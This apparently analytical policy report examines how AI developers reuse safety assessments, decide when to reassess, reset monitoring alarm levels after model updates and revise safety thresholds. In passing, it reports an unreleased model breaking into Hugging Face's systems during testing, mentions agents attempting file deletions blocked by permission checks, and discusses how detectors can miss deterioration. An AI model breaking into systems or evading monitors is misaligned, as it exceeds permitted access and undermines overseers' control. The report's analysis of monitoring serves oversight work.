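In July 2026 Anthropic used a similar argument for Claude Opus 5 under its own policy. It judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of the earlier Mythos 5. Because Opus 5 did not advance the frontier of capability, Anthropic ran only automated tests. It ran no sessions in which experts try to extract dangerous help, no trials of how much the model helps people, and no dedicated tests for chemical weapons.

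Anthropic ran the tests on several snapshots of the model from different points in training, and on a version without safeguards against harmful requests, and reported the highest score for each test. This is a cautious choice, since it makes the model look as capable as the tests allow. Most of the results gave no sign that Opus 5 was the weaker model:

| Test | Opus 5 compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|
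| Virology questions that include images | Slightly higher (0.59 against 0.56) |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences, without earlier attempts to learn from | Similar or slightly higher |
| The same task, with graded reports from eight earlier attempts and more time | Slightly lower on all measures but one |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | Equal or higher |
| Running a protein-design project alone | Much worse, in three runs |

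The small experiment in the last row decided the matter. A model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan the design of 30 proteins that bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts at different effort settings. In one, it stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributes the failures to the model's tendency to build increasingly elaborate checks on its own work, and concluded that this limits its value as a substitute for scarce experts in long, open-ended research.

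Three runs are weak evidence of a difference between models. If the two models were equally good and only one of the three runs succeeded, that run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time by chance. The runs used an early snapshot, so the final model may have had less of the checking habit. A human supervisor could also tell the model to stop checking and move on. The experiment therefore shows more about how well Opus 5 works alone than about how much it could help a team of people, which is the danger Anthropic's higher biological threshold describes.

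Anthropic's conclusion may still be right. Its staff also saw the excessive checking in other work, and quick tests probably do overstate how useful a model is in long projects. But the evidence would fit awkwardly into the Code's comparison, where all the benchmark scores have to be equal or lower. Opus 5 scored higher on several. To use the Code's exemption, Anthropic would have to show that these increases were within the margin of error or didn't matter, and the protein experiment would be a thin basis for the second claim. (Anthropic handles its duties under the Code in a separate compliance framework, and the system card doesn't claim the exemption.)

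Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same biological protections as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. They include real-time conversation filters, controls on who may bypass those filters, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. Anthropic already treated Opus 4.8 as capable of helping people with basic training make known weapons, and these protections are meant for that level of danger.

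But Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in the automated biological tests. If the same share of malicious users gets past the filters, those users now get help from a stronger model. Anthropic therefore relied on Mythos 5 for the upper limit on ability and on Opus 4.8 for the protections. That works only if the protections are strong enough for every model below the higher threshold, even one just below it.

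In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic changed the safeguards along with the model's ability. In a test of attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Opus 5 produced 99 complete working exploits, compared with 132 for Mythos 5 and 2 for Opus 4.8, a large difference from both. Anthropic gave Opus 5 roughly the safeguards of Fable 5, its most capable model open to the public, instead of those of Opus 4.8, except that Opus 5 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps programmers fix them.

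### Cheaper and more widely available

Even if Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5, it could add more risk if many more people can use it. In an invented example, 10 people a year try to misuse an older model that only selected customers can reach. Of these, 5% get past the safeguards, and each who does has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The expected number of disasters is 10 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.01 a year. The new model is less capable, so that chance falls to 1%, but the model is open to everybody and 200 people a year try to misuse it. Again, 5% get past the safeguards, so the expected number is 200 × 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.1 a year. The risk is ten times as high, even though the new model would pass a comparison based only on capability.

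A low price can have a similar effect in tasks such as hacking, where an attacker can try repeatedly and see which attempt worked. Suppose the older model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 1% of the time. With $1,000, an attacker can make 100 attempts and has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the new model costs $2.50 per attempt and succeeds 0.5% of the time, the attacker can make 400 attempts with the same budget and has an 87% chance.

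The Code lists release strategy, number of users and ease of running a model at scale among the possible sources of risk, so a developer should consider all three before calling a model similarly safe. In its conclusions on biology, Anthropic compares what Opus 5 and Mythos 5 can do but doesn't estimate how many more people would have access to Opus 5. The effect of wider access may be modest here, because Anthropic already offered the public Fable 5, which it considers at least as capable overall as Opus 5. Fable 5 would then be the better comparison for the effect of access, and Mythos 5 for the upper limit on ability.

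### When is a fresh assessment due?

A developer that reuses safety assessments for new models needs a rule for when to do a new one. The first rules used *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a model is trained with twice as much computing power as the last one, and the methods are twice as efficient, its effective compute is four times as high.

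Three leading developers chose different multiples and later dropped them. The middle column is based on the illustrative assumption that computing power grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Time to reach that multiple | Later rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every twofold rise (2023) | 3.3 months | Any new or updated release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't cover (2025) |
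| Anthropic | A fourfold rise, or six months of accumulated improvements such as further training (2024) | 6.7 months | A report on all models every three to six months, plus a system card for each new model (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold rise, or three months of further training (2024) | 8.7 months | Regular testing, without a fixed multiple (2025) |

Anthropic's fourfold rule of 2024 compared a new model with the last one to receive a *comprehensive assessment*, regardless of any models released in between, and that feature is worth keeping. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. No single step comes near fourfold, but the fourth release after a comprehensive assessment has 1.5⁴, or about 5.1, times the effective compute of the assessed model, so it would need a comprehensive assessment too.

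The rule's weakness was that effective compute is hard to estimate and, like other measures of training, leaves out gains from new tools or from letting the model work longer on each answer. The time limits in the Anthropic and Google rules dealt with this only roughly.

The Opus 5 card describes a process with no numerical trigger. Anthropic tests every new model, but it may leave out expensive work, such as trials with people, for models that "do not push the capability frontier", because it considers these tests unlikely to change the result. This saves effort when a model is clearly weaker than one already assessed. The decision was much less clear for Opus 5, which had the highest overall capability score Anthropic had measured, though by less than the margin of error. Anthropic also has to decide whether a model is at the frontier before it has the results of the expensive tests, which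 might have shown that it is.

OpenAI's 2025 rule covers more kinds of change. Its examples include letting customers train a model further, releasing the model's parameters, and small updates that prove unexpectedly capable. But OpenAI has to judge what counts as a "plausible chance", and an unexpected gain triggers the rule only if someone has tested the update.

The Code combines quick checks with full assessments. Developers choose their own trigger points for quick checks, based on factors such as time, training compute, new tools or wider access, and must justify the choice. METR suggests a check at each doubling of effective compute, after each later stage of training, before new teams get access, and before the model gets new tools.

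Developers must do a full reassessment before release, and again when something has materially undermined the argument that the model's risk is acceptable. That could be further training, new tools, a change in use, a serious incident, or a better test that casts doubt on the old results. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the reassessment before the change reaches the market. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the models haven't changed, are about to be overtaken by a better one, or count as similarly safe for every risk.

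The Code doesn't define a "material" change. A developer that improves a model a little every month could decide each time that the change is immaterial. It could avoid this by borrowing from Anthropic's older rule and measuring every update against the last fully assessed version.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device get future changes approved in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Normally a maker has to apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would discourage regular retraining. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in December 2022, and the agency completed its guidance for AI devices two years later.

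In such a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the results an update must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then release any update that falls within the plan and passes the tests, without a new application. It can't release an update that fails, and a change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

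Suppose a program finds signs of bleeding in brain scans and detects 92% of cases. The plan allows the maker to retrain it on images from new scanners, but not to add other diseases. Each update must run on 1,000 scans that show bleeding and were not used in training, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be above 90%. An update that finds 920 cases passes, because the interval starts at 90.3%. One that finds 915 fails, because the interval starts at 89.8%. The limit stays at 90% however many updates follow, so performance can't slide far. (The maker needs fresh scans from time to time, because if it tries enough versions on the same 1,000, one will pass by luck.)

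US law also settles the question that the EU Code leaves open. Many makers bring a medical device to the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one, and that device can then usually serve as the comparator for the next. But if a device has changed under a predetermined change control plan, only the version that the FDA authorised before those changes can be the comparator.

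These plans work well for a narrow device because its maker can list the changes worth making and test their main effects. The brain-scan program has one task, doctors can establish the right answer for each scan, and the harm from an error is fairly well understood. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, some of them malicious, and its developer retrains it partly to give it abilities that nobody has listed.

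Those abilities can also appear outside the area the developer meant to improve. Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 for cybersecurity, but Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits where Opus 4.8 had produced 2. Anthropic attributes this skill to general improvement. A plan that permitted better programming, provided the model passed programming tests, would have allowed this change. To detect it, the plan would have needed tests for hacking and for every other danger that might grow with general ability, which amounts to a full assessment.

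A plan may still suit the narrower parts of an AI system. The company with the hypothetical agent could state in advance that it will retrain its filter on new examples of forbidden actions. It could accept an update only if the retrained filter stops at least half of a stored set of attempted forbidden actions and blocks no more than 1% of legitimate actions. The stored attempts come from the current model, though, so the plan would have to end when the company replaces that model.

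## How should alarm levels be reset when a deployed model is updated?

Tests before release can't show everything a new version will do, so the company also monitors it in use. The alarm levels for that monitoring usually come from the old version's record, because the new version doesn't have one yet. Keeping the old levels may mean that a harmless change sets off alarms for months, but recalculating them at once may hide a real deterioration.

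### How aviation sets alarm levels and targets

Under ICAO's rolling method, an organisation sets an indicator's alarm levels at one, two and three standard deviations above its recent mean. In the example in ICAO's *Alert levels calculation*, four yearly rates have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the levels for the fifth year are 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5. An alarm goes off if one reading is above the highest level, two in a row are above the middle one, or three in a row are above the lowest.

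If monthly readings are normally distributed around a constant mean, a false alarm occurs about once in 200 months, or 17 years. But a company that tracks 40 independent indicators would get one about every five months. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a textbook chapter on statistical process control, explains why the highest alarm level is usually three standard deviations from the mean. Walter Shewhart, who devised control charts, wanted both false alarms and missed changes to be rare, and he thought the right balance depended largely on the cost of investigating false alarms.

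Authorities derive improvement targets from the same record. TCAA, Tanzania's civil aviation authority, suggests a percentage improvement on the previous year's mean, for example 5%. That is small compared with the usual variation. If an indicator has a mean of 4.0 and a monthly standard deviation of 0.8, the target is 3.8, and a company that hadn't improved would still reach it by chance about one year in five.

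ICAO cautions against setting targets for the number of safety reports. A maximum discourages people from reporting, and a minimum encourages them to report trivial matters. A target for the number of actions an automatic detector flags has a similar weakness, because engineers can meet it by making the detector less sensitive.

ICAO also considers alarm levels most reliable for purely technical systems with plenty of data, such as aircraft engines, and less so where people interact with the technology. An AI agent may produce as much data as an engine, but its users keep changing what they ask it to do. (ICAO has since expanded its guidance on analysing safety data in ICAO's *Safety Intelligence Manual*, which accompanies rules applicable from November 26, 2026.)

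### An update from 4.0 to 5.0

In another invented example, a detector flags 4.0 of an agent's actions per 10,000 tasks in an average month, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The alarm levels are one, two and three standard deviations above the average, or 4.8, 5.6 and 6.4. The company installs a new model, and the rate rises by 25%, to 5.0.

Suppose every monthly reading after the update is 5.0. With the old levels, the alarm goes off in the third month, because three readings in a row are above 4.8. If the company recalculates the levels from the new mean as soon as it installs the update, they become 5.8, 6.6 and 7.4. These are all above 5.0, so the alarm doesn't go off.

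Real readings fluctuate, so the old levels don't always raise an alarm this quickly. They raise one by the third month only about one time in three, and take seven months on average. With the reset levels, an alarm takes 17 years on average, the same as for an agent whose rate never changed.

If the company resets the alarm levels at once, it accepts a 25% increase that nobody has decided is acceptable. TCAA treats any rate within the alarm levels as acceptable for that period, so 5.0 would count as acceptable after the reset. The target also moves to 4.75, which is 5% below the new mean. A company that reached it could report an improvement even though the rate was 19% higher than before the update. If the company resets at every release, the acceptable rate can keep rising, which is one reason to keep a fixed baseline alongside the rolling one.

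Never resetting the alarm levels doesn't work either. From the third month on, readings of 5.0 would keep the alarm ringing, and staff would learn to ignore it. If a fault then raised the rate to 7.0, they might assume the alarm was still ringing for the old reason. If the levels were based on the new version, two readings of 7.0 would set off a new alarm.

Alarm levels based on the old version show whether the new version is worse, and levels based on the new version show whether it has changed since its release. The company can use both for a while and retire the old levels once it has explained the difference.

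When an update lowers the rate, the company should reset the alarm levels sooner. If the rate falls to 3.0 and the old levels stay in place, the rate can later rise by a third, back to 4.0, with almost no chance of an alarm. But the company still has to check that the fall is real, because the number of flags also drops when the detector misses more actions.

### How long a new record takes

Alarm levels for an updated model have to be set from new readings. According to *Looking for Signals on SPC charts*, a textbook chapter, the alarm rules used on these charts work best with 20 to 30 readings and miss more changes with fewer. At one reading a month, collecting that many takes about two years, and the company will probably have replaced the model by then.

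Three readings are far too few to estimate the standard deviation. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the figure the company calculates from them. With 24 readings, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.4 times that figure.

The company can take readings more often, but each one will then cover fewer tasks and vary more by chance. If chance alone causes the standard deviation of 0.8 in the monthly readings, the agent does about 62,500 tasks a month, of which 25 lead to a flag. A weekly reading would include about six flags and have a standard deviation of about 1.7. The company would have its 20 readings in five months instead of 20 months, but the alarm levels would be so far above the mean that a single reading could reveal only a very large change.

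Alarm levels also go out of date when usage changes. If customers give the agent four times as many tasks, chance scatter halves to 0.4, so the levels for a mean of 4.0 should drop to 4.4, 4.8 and 5.2. Readings of 5.0 would then set off an alarm in the second month.

Many organisations reset their levels on a fixed date, so the record they use can mix data from two versions. If the year's record contains six months averaging 4.0 and six averaging 5.0, the mean is 4.5, the standard deviation rises to about 0.94, and the levels are 5.4, 6.4 and 7.3, which suit neither version. It is better to start a new record on the day of the update.

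### Finding the cause before resetting

A rise from 4.0 to 5.0 can happen because the new version behaves worse, customers have started giving it harder tasks, or the detector flags different things. It can also happen by chance. The company can tell most of these explanations apart by comparing the two versions under the same conditions.

One way is to **replay a frozen set of tasks** on both versions. With ordinary tasks, the company would need about 700,000 per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 4.0 forbidden actions per 10,000 tasks from 5.0. But it can build the set from difficult situations in which forbidden actions are common. If the old version takes a forbidden action in 8% of these tasks and the new version in 10%, also a 25% increase, about 3,200 tasks per version are enough.

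The company has to rerun the old version alongside the new one, instead of using the old version's stored results. Suppose it collects 100 tasks in which the old version took a flagged action, but the old version does so only one time in five when it repeats such a task. The stored record shows 100 flagged actions, but a rerun would give about 20. An equally bad new version would also give about 20, so it would look five times as safe as the old version if the company compared it with the stored record.

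Replaying an agent's work also requires a simulated environment, because if the new version opens a different file at the third step, the recorded responses to the old version's later steps no longer apply. Real tasks may contain customers' private data. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that storing less sensitive data can leave too little detail to trace what happened. The same trade-off limits how realistic a replay set can be.

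The company can also **run both versions side by side** on live traffic, assigning each task to one at random. Both versions then get equally hard tasks on average, so a change in what customers ask for can't explain a difference between them. The comparison needs the same 700,000 tasks per version. A service with 10 million tasks a month could finish in about four days, but the example company, with 62,500, would need almost two years, so it would have to rely mainly on replay.

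Not everyone can make this comparison. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that organisations typically lack a parallel stream of data from before a change. Their example is a hospital that has just introduced an AI scribe, a program that writes notes on medical visits. A model's developer may still have the old version, but customers usually can't run it.

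The two comparisons together narrow down the cause:

| Cause of the rise to 5.0 | Replay of frozen tasks | Side by side on live traffic |
|---|---|---|
| New version behaves worse | New version has more flags | Old 4.0, new 5.0 |
| Customers give harder tasks | No difference | Both 5.0 |
| Detector raises more false alarms about the new version | New version has more flags | Old 4.0, new 5.0 |
| Chance | No difference | Both 4.0 |

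Neither comparison distinguishes worse behaviour from a detector that reacts differently to the new version, so the company has to check the detector separately.

#### Adjusting for harder tasks

If the company can't run the versions side by side, it can calculate their flag rates for the same mix of tasks. Suppose that before the update, 80% of tasks were routine, with 2 flags per 10,000, and 20% were hard, with 12 flags per 10,000. The overall rate was 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.0 per 10,000. The table shows two ways the rate could have risen to 5.0 after the update.

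| | Share of hard tasks | Flags per 10,000 routine tasks | Flags per 10,000 hard tasks | Overall rate | Rate at the old mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20% | 2 | 12 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Harder tasks, same behaviour | 30% | 2 | 12 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Same tasks, worse behaviour | 20% | 2.5 | 15 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The company must classify each task by what the customer asked for, not by what the agent did. If it counts a task as hard whenever the agent takes more than 50 steps, and the new version takes more steps on the same tasks, routine tasks will move into the hard group. Part of a real deterioration would then look like a change in the tasks customers request.

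If harder tasks explain the whole rise, the company has good reason to reset its alarm levels for the new mix of tasks. But the people affected by the agent's actions still face 25% more of those actions per task, so the adjustment doesn't justify a higher limit. If the rate is near the limit, the company may have to restrict the hard tasks.

#### Checking the detector

A detector misses some forbidden actions and flags some harmless ones. The true rate of forbidden actions is

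true rate = (flags − false alarms) / share of forbidden actions that the detector catches.

Suppose that 1.0 of the old version's 4.0 flags per 10,000 tasks was a false alarm and the detector caught 80% of forbidden actions. The true rate of forbidden actions was then (4.0 − 1.0) / 0.8, or 3.75 per 10,000 tasks. If the new version describes its actions in a different style and false alarms double to 2.0, the detector raises 5.0 flags although the true rate is still 3.75. If false alarms stay at 1.0 but the detector now catches only 60% of forbidden actions, the true rate is 6.7 if it raises 5.0 flags.

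The detector can also hide a deterioration completely. If the true rate rises from 3.75 to 5.0 and the share the detector catches falls to 60%, the number of flags stays at 4.0, and no alarm level would reveal the change.

False alarms are easy to count, because staff can review all of the 31 or so flags in a month. Missed forbidden actions are harder to find. The old version's detector missed only 0.75 per 10,000 tasks, so reviewers who checked 10,000 unflagged tasks at random would probably find one or none. The company can instead plant known forbidden actions in test runs and count how many the detector catches. With 100 planted actions for each version, a drop in the catch rate from 80% to 60% is about three standard errors. The planted actions have to resemble what the new version would really do, and it is uncertain whether they will.

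User reports provide another check. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. If user complaints about an agent rise after an update but the detector's flags don't, the company should suspect the detector first. If the company also updates the detector, it should run the old and new versions on the same month of stored logs before comparing rates.

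### Serious failures start again from zero

Flagged actions are common enough to count. Serious failures, such as deleting a customer's only copy of its accounts, may never have happened. If each task has a chance *p* of a serious failure, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

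(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

After a year and 750,000 tasks without a serious failure, the company can say that the old version's failure rate is probably below 4 per million. After the new version's first month and 62,500 tasks without a serious failure, that upper bound is 48 per million, twelve times as high. The bound is higher because the company has much less evidence about the new version, not because the new version is more dangerous. If the company updates the model every three months, no version completes more than 187,500 tasks, so the bound never falls below 16 per million, however safe the agent is.

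A first month without serious failures is weak evidence that an update hasn't made them more common. If the update raised the true rate from 1 per million to 10 per million, the new version would still have a better than even chance of no serious failures in its first month, and about a one in seven chance of none in its first three months.

The company could count part of the old version's record as evidence about the new one, much as the NRC blends a plant's record with the industry's. Giving the old record a weight of one tenth would lower the new version's bound after a month from 48 to 22 per million. But the data don't determine the right weight, and the old record becomes less relevant the more the update changes the model.

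Aviation's formula doesn't help when every past reading is zero, because the mean and standard deviation are then zero too, and the first failure exceeds all three alarm levels. Investigating the first serious failure is the right response, but the formula would raise the same alarms for a failure that happened by bad luck in a very safe system. ICAO advises organisations to review indicators that always show the same value, such as zero, because they are unlikely to help managers make decisions.

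Near misses, which are more frequent than accidents, can fill part of the gap. For example, an agent may often try to delete a file and be stopped only by a permission check. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries track near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for tracking them. Such tracking would give a new version a record within weeks, although an update can also change how often a near miss becomes an accident.

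The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent. If thousands of customers use agents built on one model, a single malicious web page could make all the agents fail on the same day, after months without a failure. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve economists in a personal capacity, models this kind of shared failure and finds that adding more agents doesn't dilute it.

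They also prove that monitoring can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible. The proof depends largely on the assumption that a reviewer can't stop the harmful action in time. This is realistic for an agent that can send a payment in a second, but not for one that has to wait for a person's approval. Until a new version has a track record, the company can therefore require approval for its irreversible actions and use alarm levels for the reversible ones.

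### Newer methods for monitoring AI

Some AI researchers have adopted the aviation-style formula almost unchanged. In *Continuous Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI via Deterministic Knowledge Graph Structures*, Gupta, Haque and colleagues (2025) have a language model turn news articles into a network of people, places and relations, and compare it with a network that fixed rules produce from the same articles. Their system raises an alarm when the difference exceeds its past mean by more than a chosen number of standard deviations. They compared nine models on three dates. The results show that the measurements can differ between models and over time, but three dates are too few to show how often the system would raise false alarms or how to reset the alarm level after an update.

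Another weakness of alarm levels is that somebody has to choose the indicator in advance. An update may leave the number of flagged actions unchanged but make an AI scribe omit patients' allergies, which nobody thought to count. A human reader might notice this after a few notes, and Zhou and colleagues' method, from October 2026, is meant to do the same while controlling false alarms.

It works like a series of bets. Before each new case, the program uses the earlier cases to guess what has changed, for example that notes mention allergies less often. It then scores the new case on that feature and subtracts the average score in a *calibration set*, a sample of cases from before any change. The difference is the return *r* on the bet. The program's total winnings *M* after each case are

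new *M* = (1 + old *M*) × (1 + *λr*),

where *λ* is the size of the bet. The 1 is a fresh stake for each case, because the change could begin at any time.

Suppose the program raises an alarm when *M* reaches 200. If nothing has changed, the returns average about zero and *M* grows by about 1 per case, so a false alarm comes after about 200 cases. If a change makes every return 0.4 and the bet size is 0.5, each case multiplies the total by 1.2 and the alarm goes off at the 20th case. A company with 62,500 tasks a month would want far fewer false alarms, so it could raise the threshold to a million. The same change would then set off the alarm at the 66th case. Real changes would usually take longer to detect because they don't show up so strongly in every case.

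Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three real datasets, including one from a clinical AI scribe. It detected changes faster than fixed-indicator monitors with the same false alarm rate. Their mathematical guarantee applies only as the calibration set becomes very large, but in their experiments 30 cases were enough to control false alarms. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most monitoring proposals, although the datasets don't cover agents that act on their own.

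Teams using the method still have to decide when to reset. A calibration set from the old version would make it react to harmless differences too, such as shorter sentences, while one from the new version lets it detect only what changes after the update. Thirty cases also provide almost no information about rare failures. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 30 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

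Other recent work proposes procedures that nobody appears to have tested yet. Sidhu and colleagues (July 2026) want developers to balance false alarms against missed incidents and to review that balance periodically. They say that keeping detectors up to date as models change is still an open problem. A periodic review would be too slow for a model that changes every few weeks, so developers should also recalibrate after every major change. ICAO already tells organisations to review their safety objectives routinely and after major changes in their operations or environment.

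*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a November draft about autonomous robots, proposes a baseline that includes the conditions of use as well as the robot's scores. A warehouse robot's baseline would cover the layout and kinds of task it was certified for. If the robot's behaviour moves too far from the baseline, the operator restricts what it may do. If the warehouse has changed instead, the old baseline no longer applies, so the operator recertifies the robot under the new conditions. For the invented agent, the baseline would record that 20% of tasks were hard, so a rise to 30% would prompt a review before anyone blamed the new version. Eide and Holt concede that no single number can measure distance from this baseline and that operators would have to choose several indirect measures.

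Their rule for updates is useful for other systems too. After certifying a new version, the operator replaces the baseline and drops the old version's scores, but keeps every confirmed failure of the old version as a required test for the new one. A company that followed this rule could reset its alarm levels without losing what it learned from past failures.

Eide and Holt also base a robot's permissions on its worst confirmed behaviour instead of its average. They set aside a single bad reading until it happens again or the operator shows that it wasn't a measurement error. Otherwise, faulty sensors would eventually reduce every robot's permissions to nothing. For serious failures, an operator should investigate at once instead of waiting for a repeat. At a rate of 10 failures per million tasks, the invented agent would take another 100,000 tasks on average, or more than six weeks, to fail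 again.

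## Who may move a threshold, and how can outsiders tell why it moved?

A company can also silence an alarm by changing the threshold. Suppose the company with the invented agent raises its limit from 2% to 3%. It may have added automatic backups that let customers recover most deleted files, so each unauthorised action does less harm. Or the next version may have scored 2.4%, above the old limit, a week before its launch. The change in the published policy is the same either way, and the company can say that it has learned from experience.

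Developers need to be able to revise their thresholds, because they wrote many of them before any model had the abilities in question. But the company that revises a threshold usually also tests the model against it and earns money from the model. An outsider who sees only the old and new text can't tell whether the company changed the threshold because it learned something or because it wanted to launch the model.

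### What the policies commit developers to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI researchers, scored twelve developers' policies on 65 weighted criteria taken largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. It publishes each company's score on each criterion, with the supporting passages and the reasoning. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

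Every developer scored below 25% on defining its *risk tolerance*, the most risk it is willing to accept. The study recommends that companies state this as a probability and a severity of harm, partly because any later weakening would then be visible. If a company raised its stated tolerance from a 1% to a 2% yearly chance of $500 million in damage, anyone could see the change. Most policies instead use words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which would let a company accept twice as much risk without editing its policy.

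The researchers also found that some commitments had become weaker or less specific between editions without a clear justification. They conclude that without change logs and stated reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening.

The scores rate written policies, so a careful company with a vague policy may score low. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Two of them, Campos and Papadatos, also led the work on the framework that supplied the criteria. The finding about change logs depends much less on the scoring than the rankings do, since anyone can check whether a company published its reasons for a change.

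California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although, according to the study, it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that expects to break one of its rules therefore has a reason to change the rule first.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, replaced the original pledge to pause with separate lists of the company's own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

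A reasonable argument for the change is that if one company stops and the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous models a few months later from less careful developers. But that argument was available in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. By February 2026 the pledge had become more likely to constrain Anthropic, which was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold. Anthropic could answer that in 2023 it didn't yet know whether competitors and governments would follow its example. They did so only in part. Eight of the twelve policies that METR compared in 2025 had conditions for halting development.

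So the revision fits both explanations, and its timing doesn't show which is right. The SaferAI study says a developer should commit to pausing when it can't achieve the required controls, and by that standard the new policy is weaker whatever the motive. The company had received the study's highest score two months before it weakened the policy.

Anthropic can still slow down voluntarily. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and the policy would have given them no grounds to complain if it hadn't happened. Anthropic's share prospectus also separates the company's plans from its advice to others. Its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development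 or release timelines", according to the passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons

Later in 2026, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold depends on whether a team would "otherwise" need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

A later edition could change two parts of this wording. One is the number of specialists. A model that could replace any of the world's 3,000 best specialists except the top 300 would cross a threshold of "a few thousand" but not one of "a few hundred", so any reader could see that changing the first to the second loosened the threshold. The other is the meaning of "otherwise", which can matter just as much. If Anthropic replaced the 2023 models in its explanatory footnote with those of 2026, the main sentence would stay the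 same, but a new model would have to provide much more help before it counted as dangerous.

The threshold "a few hundred specialists" does not correspond to any test result. When graders estimated in November that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce work done with Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had to judge whether that was enough to meet it. A company can tighten or loosen a threshold like this by interpreting results differently, and the change would not appear in a change log.

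### OpenAI rewrites its framework

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, describes two developments that had made the company's work on safeguards more urgent. An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and there was preliminary evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

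Under the old text of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. When OpenAI last revised the framework, in April 2025, the online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the framework for not yet specifying the responses to Critical thresholds. Sixteen months later, OpenAI had a model that might need those responses.

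When OpenAI reported that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, it added that it had first published its Preparedness Framework in 2023, well before models came near this level. That gap is a good reason to revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dates from that year. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI describes the new measures as part of a wider tightening, not only a response to the break-in.

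There are also reasons for suspicion. A company that rewrites its most important threshold just as its first model reaches it has an obvious interest in the result. Constantin reports that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team, which owned the framework, in July. The company described this as streamlining before a possible stock market listing.

On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under its old framework, which was still in force although the rewrite had been announced. That was the right order, because everybody will be able to see if the new text treats Astra more leniently. If OpenAI had published the new text before rating Astra, outsiders would have had to guess how the model stood under the old one.

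OpenAI has promised to involve outside organisations in the revision, but it is unclear which ones or whether they can block a change. It is also unclear whether the revision is finished. OpenAI's two November posts about limits on AI development don't mention a new version of the framework.

### A limit designed to move

The more recent of those posts, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, sets out the November 30 proposal for shared limits that rise with human abilities and with confidence in safety measures. The proposal would also require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

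Developers have less reason to resist a strict limit if they know how to get it raised. If they expect a permanent limit to block useful systems long after the danger has passed, they will resist it or agree only to a very high one. Setting the rule for raising a limit before anyone needs it also makes it harder to invent a convenient reason later.

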